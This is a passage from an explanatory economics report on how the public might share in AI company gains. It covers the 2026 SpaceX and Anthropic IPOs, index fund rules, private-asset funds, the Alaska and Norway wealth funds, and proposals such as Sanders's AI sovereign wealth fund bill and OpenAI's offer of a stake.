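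### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with his AI company xAI in February 2026 and listed in June. Its IPO valued the company more highly than Anthropic's IPO valued Anthropic, but raised less money.

| | SpaceX, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| Raised in the IPO | $75 billion | $81 billion |
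| Raised with the banks' extra shares | $86 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Fraction of the company sold in the IPO | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Small investors' share of the IPO | about 20% | about 15% |
| Rise on the first day | 19.2% | 17.1% |

SpaceX first planned to reserve 30% of its IPO for small investors. Most of its value had built up while it was private. Investors valued it at $800 billion in 2025 and $1.25 trillion after its merger with xAI, which accounted for part of the increase.

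OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027. Its March fundraising valued it at about $852 billion, up from $500 billion the previous October. If the $852 billion includes the $122 billion it raised, earlier shareholders gained about 46% in five months. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. A listing would add to the supply, but judging by the 2026 listings, OpenAI would probably offer the public only around 5% of the company at first.

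### When index funds buy

Most small investors own shares through index funds, which buy a company only once it joins the index they follow. The main indexes have very different rules for adding newly listed companies.

| | Nasdaq-100 | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Largest non-financial companies on Nasdaq | About 500 large American companies on the main exchanges |
| Wait after listing | 15 trading days if the company ranks among the index's 40 largest | 12 months |
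| Profit | No test | Positive over the last four quarters combined, and in the latest quarter |
| Shares open to public trading | No minimum, but a lower weight if few are | At least 10% |
| Decision | Made by formula | Made by a committee |
| Earliest date for Anthropic | About 10 December 2026 | Late November 2027 |

In spring 2026, Nasdaq adopted its fast route into the Nasdaq-100 for large newly listed companies. QQQ, the largest fund that tracks the index, has about $457 billion invested. If Anthropic had a 1% weight in the index, QQQ alone would have to buy about $4.6 billion of the company's shares, or 4% of those sold to the public.

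S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, also considered a shorter wait, asking investors in April 2026 whether to cut it from 12 months to six for the largest companies. In June it decided against the change, saying that exceptions "should not be granted solely based on market capitalization", FitzGerald reports. SpaceX therefore cannot join before June 2027.

Anthropic may have to wait longer than a year because of the profit test. It reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, most of it an accounting charge on debt that converts into shares. The charge used no cash, but it counts in the test. If Anthropic records another such charge for the weeks before the listing, its four-quarter total could stay negative until it reports results for the end of 2027. The committee could then add the company but would not have to.

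The renter's retirement account tracks the S&P 500, so her fund cannot buy Anthropic directly for at least a year. Savers in funds that track the whole American market may own it sooner, because some of those indexes add very large newly listed companies within days.

Traders can predict an index fund's purchases, buy the shares first and sell them to the fund at a higher price. Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that a company's shares rose by an average of 7.4% on joining the S&P 500 in the 1990s, but by less than 1% in the 2010s. This cost to savers has therefore almost vanished for ordinary additions, though it could be larger for a company with few shares available to trade.

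### Returns after IPOs

Whether the wait hurts the renter depends on how new shares do after their first day. Ritter studied 1,526 companies that listed between 1975 and 1984 in *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991). People who bought at the first day's closing price and held for three years earned 34%, compared with 62% on similar companies that were already listed. In his updated data, which cover listings from 1980 onwards, new companies trail the whole market by about 20 percentage points over three years.

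Small companies cause most of that shortfall. Companies with more than about $100 million in yearly sales have roughly kept up with the market, and both Anthropic and SpaceX are far above that level. That does not guarantee they will keep up too, because few companies in the record were worth even a tenth as much.

The price is a better reason for caution. Anthropic's revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025. The offer price valued the company at about 46 times its annual sales, based on the first-half rate. That is reasonable only if revenue keeps growing very quickly and much of it becomes profit. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford's business school quoted by Cameron, says the valuation assumes that Anthropic "wins at absolutely everything". This may be too harsh, since the valuation would fall to about 15 times sales if Anthropic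 tripled its sales and the share price stayed the same.

On average, S&P 500 savers have lost little by buying newly listed companies a year late, and with smaller companies they would probably have gained. But an average over thousands of companies is weak evidence about one AI company. If Anthropic doubles in value before it joins the index, the renter will miss the gain except for the part she gets through Amazon and Alphabet.

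### Funds that hold private AI shares

Small investors can already buy into some private companies through funds registered with the SEC. The ARK Venture Fund, which has held OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, has a $500 minimum investment and does not require investors to be accredited. It costs about 2.9% a year, compared with 0.03% for Vanguard's S&P 500 fund.

That difference becomes large over time. Suppose listed shares earn 8% a year and private companies earn 10%, both before fees. After 20 years, $10,000 would grow to about $46,300 in the index fund and $39,400 in the venture fund, net of fees. The private companies would have to earn nearly 11% a year for the venture fund to match the index fund.

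Managers of such funds must estimate the value of the private shares, often from the latest fundraising. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev found that the reported valuations of 135 American start-ups, each above $1 billion, averaged 48% above fair value, mainly because the newest investors had better terms, such as a right to get their money back first.

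When a fund misestimates the value of its shares, money moves between investors. Suppose a fund has 100 shares and says each is worth $10, when the true value is $8. If the owners of ten shares cash out, the fund pays them $100. That leaves $700 of assets for the other 90 shares, or $7.78 each, so the investors who stayed have lost about 22 cents a share to those who left. Professionals who spot the error are likely to leave first.

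A fund that lists its own shares avoids this problem, because owners who want to leave sell their shares to other investors. But the share price can differ greatly from the value of the fund's holdings. Destiny Tech100, which owns stakes in SpaceX, OpenAI and other private companies, listed in March 2024 with holdings worth about $5 a share. In April its price briefly passed $100, about twenty times the value of its holdings. Most of the premium disappeared within a few months.

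Unlisted funds limit withdrawals because they cannot sell private shares quickly. ARK's fund offers to buy back 5% of its shares each quarter. If the owners of 20% ask to sell at once, each may get only a fourth of the money they asked for that quarter. Blackstone's property fund for wealthy individuals (BREIT) started rationing withdrawals in late 2022 and did not meet requests in full until early 2024. The limits protect the remaining investors from a forced sale of the fund's assets, but they are hard on someone who needs cash after losing a job.

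Some sellers offer shares in vehicles that hold a stake in a single start-up, often with several layers of fees. OpenAI warned in 2025 that it would not recognise transfers made without its permission, and that interests sold this way could be worth nothing. Listed shares avoid this problem because their ownership is clear.

### Private assets in workplace retirement plans

American law allows private assets in 401(k) plans, but employers have mostly avoided them because the law also requires employers to choose investments prudently, and workers can sue over high fees or poor choices. In August 2025 President Trump ordered officials to make it easier for plans to offer private assets. In March 2026 the Labor Department proposed a rule that would give employers some legal protection if they followed a set process, which includes examining an investment's fees, liquidity and valuation.

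Workers would probably hold private companies as a small part of target-date funds, whose managers choose the investments and shift to safer assets as retirement nears. BlackRock has described a version with 5% to 20% in private assets, and estimates that these could add half a percentage point a year to returns, or about 15% more money after 40 years.

That estimate is demanding. To add half a point a year to the fund's overall return, private assets must beat the assets they replace by five points a year after fees if they make up 10% of the fund, or by two and a half points if they make up 20%. Buyout funds, which borrow to buy mature companies, once beat the stock market by about three points a year. But in later work, Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan, whose venture fund study is cited above, found that buyout funds started after 2005 only roughly matched it. BlackRock would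 earn higher fees from the new funds.

Retirement savers are in some ways good owners of assets that are hard to sell, because many will not touch the money for decades. However, workers can usually switch funds on any day, and Choi and colleagues found that people who change jobs cash out a large part of their savings. The fund has to keep enough cash and listed shares to pay them. It also has to price its private assets every day, so the errors described above would affect workers who never chose private investments.

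The renter's possible gain from AI is also small. If her plan put 10% of her $20,000 into private assets, and a fifth of that went into AI companies, she would have $400 invested in them. If those companies tripled in value, she would gain $800. The private assets would cost her an extra 2.9% a year, or about $57.

### Changing the accredited investor rule

Nearly a fifth of households already qualify to invest in private companies under the SEC's current rule. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let other people qualify by passing an exam. Under that bill, the AI engineer earning $180,000 in the earlier example could qualify.

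Letting people invest in private markets after passing an exam would do little to change the distribution of stock ownership. If five million people passed and each invested $5,000, they would own $25 billion of private shares, equal to 0.03% of the $74 trillion of stock that American households hold. The most successful companies can raise billions from a few large investors, so the companies seeking money from small investors would more often be those that had failed to do so. Passing the exam also wouldn't protect investors from losses caused by bad luck.

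The SEC has also widened access through funds. Until 2025, its staff required funds with more than 15% of their money in private funds to sell only to accredited investors. After the SEC dropped that limit, small savers could buy a professionally chosen mix of private funds without passing an exam or meeting a wealth test. They would usually pay two sets of fees, one to the fund they bought and one to the funds it invests in.

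### How much wider listing would spread the gains

In the formula from the previous section, listing a company can change *s*, the fraction of it that each group owns, but only for gains made after the listing.

Anthropic is a useful case for estimating how much this matters. Between September 2025 and the IPO, its value rose by about $1.1 trillion, not counting the new money that investors put in. The first column of the table divides that gain using the earlier assumption about who owns private companies. The second shows the split if Anthropic had listed all its shares in September 2025 and households had owned them in the same proportions as other stock. Both columns assume that American households own all the shares.

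| Gain per household | Private until November 2026 | Fully listed from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | $5.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Next 0.9% | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| Next 9% | $9,000 | $33,000 |
| Next 40% | nothing | $3,100 |
| Bottom 50% | nothing | $190 |

Early listing would have moved a large amount of money from the top 0.1% to the rest of the richest tenth. The next 40% would have gained a useful sum, mostly through retirement accounts. The bottom half would have received about 1% of the total. The figures in the second column are also far too high, since founders and staff keep most of their shares when a company lists. If the public had been able to buy only 5.5% of Anthropic, as in the actual IPO, the average gain in the bottom half would have been about $10.

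For the 44% of families who own no stock, *s* is zero before and after a listing. Lower minimums and fractional shares do not help families that have no money left to invest.

A listing can still benefit such families through the tax term in the formula. Staff owe income tax on most share awards, and a public market lets them sell shares to pay it. Anthropic's employees held shares worth about $270 billion at the first close. If they sold a tenth of them and paid the top federal rate of 37% on the proceeds, the government would collect about $10 billion, or $73 for each American household. That is seven times what a household in the bottom half would have gained from the chance to buy 5.5% of the company a year earlier.

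## How existing citizen funds invest and pay out

A citizen fund can reach the 44% of families who own no stock, because people can benefit from it without saving money or opening an account. The two best-known funds both began with oil revenue. Alaska's Permanent Fund pays residents a yearly cash dividend. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the largest fund of its kind, covers about a quarter of the state budget.

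### The parts of a fund

A government that sets up a citizen fund must decide where the money comes from, what the managers may buy, who supervises them, how much the fund may pay out each year, and whether that money goes to people or into the government's budget. Alaska and Norway made different choices on nearly all of these.

| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Money in | At least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties | All the state's net income from oil and gas |
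| Value in 2026 | $86 billion (February) | 22,014 billion kroner, about $2.3 trillion (September) |
| Investments | Shares, bonds, property and a large private equity portfolio | Listed shares and bonds outside Norway, with a little property and renewable energy |
| Supervision | A state corporation whose trustees the governor appoints | The central bank, under a mandate from the finance ministry |
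| Yearly spending | 5% of the average value over five years | About 3% of the value |
| Recipients | The state budget, and every resident in cash | The state budget |

The spending limit decides whether a fund lasts. If *F* is the fund's value after inflation, *r* its yearly return after inflation and costs, and *p* the fraction the government takes out, then without new deposits

$$F_{t+1}=F_t\,(1+r-p)$$

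Norway's fund has earned 4.5% a year on this measure since 1998, according to *The investments* (2026) by Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund. At that return, a fund that paid out 3% a year would grow by 56% in 30 years, and one that paid out 5% would shrink by 14%. Alaska's limit allows slightly smaller withdrawals than it appears to, because it uses a five-year average, which lags behind a rising market. Alaska's recent withdrawals of about $3.8 billion a year are roughly 4.4% of its fund's current value.

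### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, shortly before oil began to flow through the pipeline from the Arctic coast, Alaskans voted to put part of the state's oil royalties into a fund. The state constitution lets lawmakers spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The fund has earned $114.5 billion since 1977, of which the state has spent $51.4 billion on dividends and services, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). The other $63.1 billion was reinvested and makes up nearly three-quarters of today's fund. The rest is oil money.

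The first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000 for each resident, children included. To qualify, people must have lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intend to stay. For more than three decades the state calculated the dividend with a formula:

$$D=\frac{0.21\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times(Y_1+Y_2+Y_3+Y_4+Y_5)}{N}$$

*Y* is the fund's income in each of the past five years and *N* is the number of eligible people. Income means interest, dividends and profits on assets sold, so unrealised gains do not count. If five years of income totalled $24 billion and 640,000 people qualified, each would get about $3,900.

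Oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left Alaska's budget with a large deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which came to $1,022 per person. A state senator and two former lawmakers sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the legislature must approve dividends each year like any other spending. In 2018 lawmakers began paying for public services out of the fund's earnings too. They left the old dividend formula in the law but have not followed it since.

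The yearly withdrawal from the Alaska Permanent Fund now provides more than 60% of the revenue that lawmakers can spend as they choose (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026), so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and health care. In 2025 Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of roughly $3,900, but the legislature approved $1,000, the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation (KMXT, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*, 2025). The approved dividend cost about $685 million, or 18% of the withdrawal, while the old formula would have taken about two-thirds.

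Alaska's 2026 dividend was $1,200, including a $200 "energy relief" payment. The Iran war had pushed oil prices far above the state's forecast, and the extra revenue paid for the $200 (Sabbatini, 2026, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*). Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that lawmakers have tended to approve bigger dividends in election years. The largest recent one, $3,284, came in 2022. But 2022 and 2026 were also years of war and expensive oil, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is due to election-year politics.

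### Did Alaskans stop working?

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Because every Alaskan gets the dividend, they compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states, with the weights chosen so that its labour market resembled Alaska's before 1982. They followed both through 2014, using the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. To check how easily chance could produce a gap between the two, they repeated the exercise with each of the other states in Alaska's place.

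The share of Alaskans with a job was almost the same as in the synthetic state, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points (17%) higher.

Lottery studies usually find that people work a little less when they have more money, so it needs explaining why Alaska's dividend had no effect on employment. Jones and Marinescu argue that some Alaskans did work less, but that residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more people. Employment held up better in these local businesses than in industries that sell outside the state, which fits their explanation.

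That explanation also limits how far the result applies to other countries. Alaska's dividend brings in money from investments elsewhere, so it adds to local demand. A national dividend financed by taxing the same country's residents would add less. The payments are small, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year in this period, which is too little to live on. The synthetic state was matched to Alaska on only about five years of pre-dividend data, when Alaska was recovering from the end of pipeline construction. The finding is good evidence that a modest universal payment does not cause a large fall in employment, but weak evidence about a payment ten times as large.

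### Poverty and inequality

Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 people a year, or 2% to 3% of the state's population, above the federal poverty line. Berman later found the largest effects among Indigenous people in rural areas, where jobs are scarce and prices are high, though the effect shrank over time.

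Cutting the dividend works like a tax of the same amount on everyone. A $2,900 cut, the difference between the governor's proposal and the 2025 dividend, costs a family of four $11,600. That is 23% of income for a family with $50,000 and 2.3% for one with $500,000. Richer families would have paid more under an income tax, which Alaska does not have. University of Alaska economists estimated in 2016 that a $1,000 cut alone would push 12,000 to 15,000 people below the poverty line.

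An equal payment to everybody should reduce income inequality, because it raises poorer people's incomes by a larger percentage. But a 2017 study by Kate Kozminski and Jungho Baek found that income inequality in Alaska rose when dividends were higher, possibly because richer families invest the money while poorer ones spend it. The study relies on a few decades of yearly figures for a single state, and oil booms raised many other incomes over the same years, so the arithmetic of equal payments seems the safer guide, at least to the immediate effect.

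### Norway's spending rule

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns part of its oil and gas fields. It puts the net revenue into its sovereign wealth fund, and parliament transfers back enough to cover the gap between the state's other revenue and its spending. Since 1996 the state has deposited about 6.3 trillion kroner and withdrawn 0.7 trillion, while investments have earned 15.2 trillion.

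Under a rule from 2001, Norway's government may spend the fund's expected return after inflation, averaged over good and bad years. Politicians first estimated that return at 4%, then lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. The IMF (2025) credits the framework with turning oil revenue into long-term financial assets and helping the government steady the economy in crises. Fund money was to pay for 26.8% of state spending in 2026, according to the government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*.

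Norway has so far kept to the rule during a boom, when spending is most tempting. For 2027 the government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). In November its budget deal with other parties added 7.4 billion. The total is about 110,000 kroner ($11,700) per resident, and roughly 60 billion kroner less than the full 3% would have allowed.

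Residents receive no cheques but benefit through hospitals, schools and pensions, and through taxes lower than these would otherwise require. Those who use public services heavily or would have paid the extra tax gain most, so it is harder than in Alaska to say who benefits.

### AI returns without an AI laboratory

Norway has no company comparable to Nvidia or OpenAI, but its fund owned shares in 7,201 companies at the end of 2025, with an average stake of 1.5% in the world's listed companies. The fund largely follows a global index and may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, except in listed property companies. Management costs are about 0.04% of the fund a year. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*, the fund returned 15.1% in 2025, and Nvidia, Alphabet and the chip designer Broadcom contributed the most.

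The gains continued in 2026. Technology companies made up 32.2% of the fund's shares in June and had returned 25.3% since January. If each industry's return is weighted by its size, technology contributed a little over half of the return on shares, or nearly a trillion kroner. That is about $18,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents in six months. By comparison, the average household in the poorer half of the United States gained $1,800 from shares and retirement plans in the second quarter. Not all the technology gains came from AI, but the technology figure also leaves out Samsung, which makes memory chips for AI. The fund classes it as a telecommunications company, and that industry returned 42.9%.

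A Norwegian cannot sell her $18,000 or borrow against it. At 3% a year, it lets the government spend about $550 more on her behalf annually. The fund is worth nearly four million kroner per person but appears on no household's balance sheet. This helps explain how Nordic countries can combine concentrated private wealth with fairly equal incomes, though only Norway has a fund this large.

Norway's fund misses most of what companies earn for their owners before they list. Since 2011 it has been able to buy unlisted shares only if the company's board has said that it intends to seek a listing. In 2019 the central bank, Norges Bank, asked for permission to buy shares in large unlisted companies, but the finance ministry did not agree. In 2024 the ministry also turned down a request to invest in private equity more generally. If the fund had held 1.5% of Anthropic throughout the rise in its value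 before its IPO, it would have gained about $19 billion, or $3,300 per resident. It received part of that gain anyway through its shares in Amazon and Alphabet. Alaska's fund has invested in private companies for years, recently with close to a fifth of its money in private equity, and pays much higher management costs for it.

### When share prices fall

The Norwegian fund lost 14.1% in 2022, when shares and bonds fell together. Its value in kroner still rose slightly, because the war in Ukraine raised gas prices, which allowed the state to deposit 1,090 billion kroner. The krone also weakened, which raised the value of foreign assets. Norway could not count on a similar offset if AI shares crashed, since a recession would probably lower the price of gas.

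Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* models a crash in which investment in AI fails to raise productivity and investors cut their profit forecasts. The shares the fund holds lose 53% of their value and its bonds gain 10%. The fund as a whole loses 35%, or 7.4 trillion kroner, which is about $140,000 per resident. The 18% estimate quoted in DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026) matches the previous year's test, when the market was less concentrated. The managers choose such scenarios for their severity and do not expect them to happen in a given year.

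If the fund fell 35% from September's value, 3% of it would be about 430 billion kroner, compared with the 616 billion the government plans to spend from it in 2027. The government could close that gap, nearly a tenth of the state budget, over several years, but until then it would be spending 4.3% of a smaller fund. Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, has said that "a lost decade would be the ultimate test" of the model, because tax revenue would drop and unemployment benefits rise at the same time, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*.

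The managers have little freedom to sell AI shares before a crash. Norges Bank (2026) advised the finance ministry against capping the fund's holdings in any company or industry, because tighter caps on single companies would have lowered returns since 1994 and AI risk spans industries. The bank prefers a rule that keeps shares near 70% of the fund, so the fund sells shares after a boom and buys them after a crash. This works only if politicians don't interfere while the fund buys into a falling market.

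Alaska's five-year average spreads a market fall over several years, but the effect on households can be larger than the fall itself. A lasting 35% loss would eventually cut the yearly withdrawal by about $1.3 billion, nearly twice what the 2025 dividend cost. Lawmakers could eliminate the dividend and still have to cut services or introduce a tax. The state could also run out of spendable earnings after several bad years while tens of billions of dollars remained in the principal, which it cannot legally spend.

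### Political pressure

Alaskans defended their dividend for a long time. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government. The dividend gave every voter a reason to protect the fund, and the principal has survived for 50 years. But the dividend was cut once the state ran short of money, because it was set by an ordinary law that the legislature could ignore.

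Norway's spending rule is not in its constitution either, and depends on agreement among the main parties. So far, pressure there has mostly concerned what the fund owns. In the negotiations over the 2026 budget, Labour and two other parties signed clauses asking the government to press Norges Bank over investments linked to Israel, The Jerusalem Post reported. *Norway government secures budget backing, preventing cabinet fall* (Solsvik and Fouche, 2025) reports that the final deal left out demands for divestment.

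In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the rules under which the country's sovereign wealth fund excludes companies on ethical grounds. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet because of their business with Israel. The government brought in temporary guidelines and asked a committee to propose new rules by October 2026. The suspension protected the fund's gains from AI, but many Norwegians saw it as giving in to pressure.

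The oil fund in the Canadian province of Alberta stagnated without any crash. Alberta set up its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976, the year Alaskans voted for theirs, and began by saving 30% of its oil and gas revenue. The province halved the deposits in the early 1980s and stopped them in 1987. For years it also moved the fund's investment income into the ordinary budget without holding back enough to offset inflation. By 2025 the fund had around C$30 billion, or about US$4,300 per resident, compared with more than $400,000 in Norway. Part of that gap exists because Norway had more oil revenue per head to save. But Alberta's legislature could also end the deposits with an ordinary vote, whereas Alaska's constitution requires them.

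### How much a fund could pay each person

The yearly payment per person is the fund's value times the payout rate, divided by the population. For a fund of $1 trillion that pays 4% to 340 million Americans, it is

$$\frac{\$1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000\times0.04}{340{,}000{,}000}\approx\$118$$

| Fund | Payout rate | People | Per person each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion, United States | 3% | 340 million | $88 |
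| $1 trillion, United States | 4% | 340 million | $118 |
| $8.5 trillion, United States | 4% | 340 million | $1,000 |
| Alaska | about 4.4% | 740,000 | $5,100, mostly as public services |
| Norway, 2027 budget | 2.7% | 5.6 million | $11,700, all through the state budget |

The renter's $118 would not cover the $132 a year that data centres have added to the average household's electricity bill in Virginia. Paying everyone $2,500 a year, the amount she would lose from a 5% pay cut, would take a fund of about $21 trillion. Norway's payments are large because it divides a huge fund among few people. To match Alaska's 2025 dividend, the United States would need a fund of $8.5 trillion, more than a tenth of the value of all the stock its households own.

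If Congress spent the $40 billion a year on services instead, the money would cover well under 1% of federal spending. The fund would take 15 years to reach $1 trillion, assuming deposits of $50 billion a year, a 4% return after inflation, and no payouts until then. Plans to fill a fund with shares in AI companies are partly meant to shorten that wait.

A $1 trillion fund would still matter to people who own almost nothing. Divided equally, it would give each household a claim worth about $7,300, more than the roughly $5,500 of stock that the average household in the bottom half owns outside retirement plans. The same claim would be negligible for the top 0.1%, who average $204 million.

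## Proposals to give the public a stake in AI companies

American politicians and AI companies have proposed building a citizen fund faster by transferring shares in AI companies directly into public ownership. The proposals differ mainly in how the public would get the shares, and therefore in who would pay for them.

| Route | Who pays | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
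| Tax paid in shares | Existing shareholders | Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | In a Senate committee since June |
| Voluntary gift | Shareholders of companies that agree | OpenAI's 5% offer | Preliminary talks in July, no deal announced since |
| Purchase | Taxpayers | South Korea's National Growth Fund | Operating |
| Shares in return for subsidies | Taxpayers and shareholders | The US government's stake in Intel | Completed in August 2025 |
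| Ordinary taxes invested in a broad fund | Whoever pays the tax | Options listed by the OpenAI Foundation | Idea only |

### A tax paid in shares

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. He had argued for it in an article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, saying that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and its wealth should therefore benefit everyone.

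Under the bill, each large AI company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of it. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million and give them to the Treasury for free. The other shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. If the company in the earlier example were large enough to qualify, the founder's stake would fall from a tenth to a twentieth, and its value would fall from $200 million to $100 million, assuming investors valued the whole company as before.

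The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, chips and other AI equipment, advanced robots, or AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that leading models passed in 2023. Nvidia would therefore owe the tax, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other lines of business, such as Alphabet, would have 90 days to split off their AI work, and the Treasury would take half of the AI business only. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%.

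The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would put a seven-member commission in charge of the shares. The president would choose members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party. The commission would vote the shares and place as many directors on each company's board as the shares allow. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With half of the votes, the commission could block most decisions, and it would effectively control companies where thousands of investors hold the other half.

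The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee the day Sanders introduced it, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The congressional newspaper Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled both chambers. If it did not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it would lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a slower version. Companies above a certain value would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares to a fund each year, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own half of each company after about 28 years. The levy would cut a yearly return of 8% to about 5.4% for other shareholders.

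### Voluntary contributions

In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper calling for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. The fund could hold both AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the money would come from. OpenAI's accompanying web page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "early and exploratory". According to the sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Anthropic had already included "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI" in a paper on possible policy responses.

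In June, President Trump talked about companies voluntarily giving the government shares so that Americans would be partners "in this revolution", Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported. According to NOTUS's *Trump Is Talking With Tech Executives*, he had been discussing the idea with technology executives, including Altman, for more than a year, and he was considering paying dividends to the public.

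In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake in the company and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. The technology news site Tom's Hardware noted that none of the other companies had said it would take part.

The administration has not settled on a plan. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump prefers equity to cash payments. Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants* cites a Semafor report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a state fund. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but little came of it.

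### Subsidies, purchases and ordinary taxes

The US government has already taken shares in return for subsidies. In August 2025 Intel gave it a stake of about 10%, worth roughly $10 billion, in exchange for grants that Congress had funded under an earlier law to support chip factories (Fortune, 2025). The government took no seat on the board. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, making the stake worth almost $50 billion, or about $145 for each American. Other chip shares also rose a lot, so the government's involvement probably explains only part of the gain.

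Patrick Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University, writes in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) that the Intel stake was one of 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total. He notes that the income goes into the general budget and that no rule directs any of it to people who lose work to AI.

Buying shares at the market price takes nothing from existing owners, but it gives the public no share of gains that investors already expect. Suppose the Treasury borrowed $1 trillion at 5.3%, the yield on its ten-year bonds in October, and bought shares that earned 8%. It would make $27 billion a year after interest, or $79 per person. If share prices fell by 20% in one year, it would lose $200 billion and still owe the interest.

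Most countries have no large AI company to tax, so their governments have to buy stakes instead. Schena writes that Canada, Britain, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have begun planning AI-focused funds. South Korea's National Growth Fund, launched in December 2025, is to invest 150 trillion won (roughly $100 billion) of public and private money in chips, AI and other industries over five years. Ordinary savers can invest in part of it, and public money absorbs the first losses. This makes investing safer for people with savings but gives nothing to people without them.

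The British government has set aside up to £500 million to back domestic AI companies, about £7 per resident. To pay every resident £100 a year at a 4% payout rate, a proposed National AI Dividend Fund for Britain would need about £170 billion, nearly 6% of the country's yearly output. Since the most valuable AI companies are American, the fund would probably have to buy most of its shares abroad, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does.

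Governments could also raise ordinary taxes and invest the money in a broad fund. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation lists options such as moving taxes from labour to capital and taxing unusually high returns, and suggests that tax rates could adjust automatically, for example when the labour share falls. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a separate levy on AI.

A public fund that bought shares with tax revenue would need no legal definition of an AI company and would own shares across the whole economy, but it would grow slowly. Raising the federal tax rate on company profits from 21% to 28% would bring in roughly $130 billion a year, based on past official estimates. If the government invested all of it at 4% after inflation and paid nothing out, the fund would reach $1 trillion after about seven years and $7 trillion after about 29.

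### What a $7 trillion fund would pay

Sanders's staff estimate that his fund would be worth $7 trillion at June's valuations, which implies that the businesses it covers were worth $14 trillion. The payment depends on the payout rate and on whether those valuations hold.

| | Value of the fund | Paid out each year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill, paying 5% | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |
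| The same fund, paying 4% | $7 trillion | $280 billion | $820 |
| Paying 4%, after a 30% fall in the companies' value | $4.9 trillion | $196 billion | $580 |
| A 5% stake in the same companies, paying 4% | $700 billion | $28 billion | $82 |
| A 5% stake in OpenAI alone, paying 4% | $43 billion | $1.7 billion | $5 |

The $280 billion from a 4% annual payout is about 2% of what American employees earn in a year. The renter's $820 would replace a third of her loss from a 5% pay cut. To pay every American $50,000 a year, the renter's full take-home pay, the fund would need to hold about $425 trillion, more than twice the net worth of all American households. A fund like this could replace wages only if AI made its companies worth many times what they are today.

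Sanders's bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund each year "as provided in appropriations Act or law", so lawmakers would have to approve the payments, much as Alaska's legislature does.

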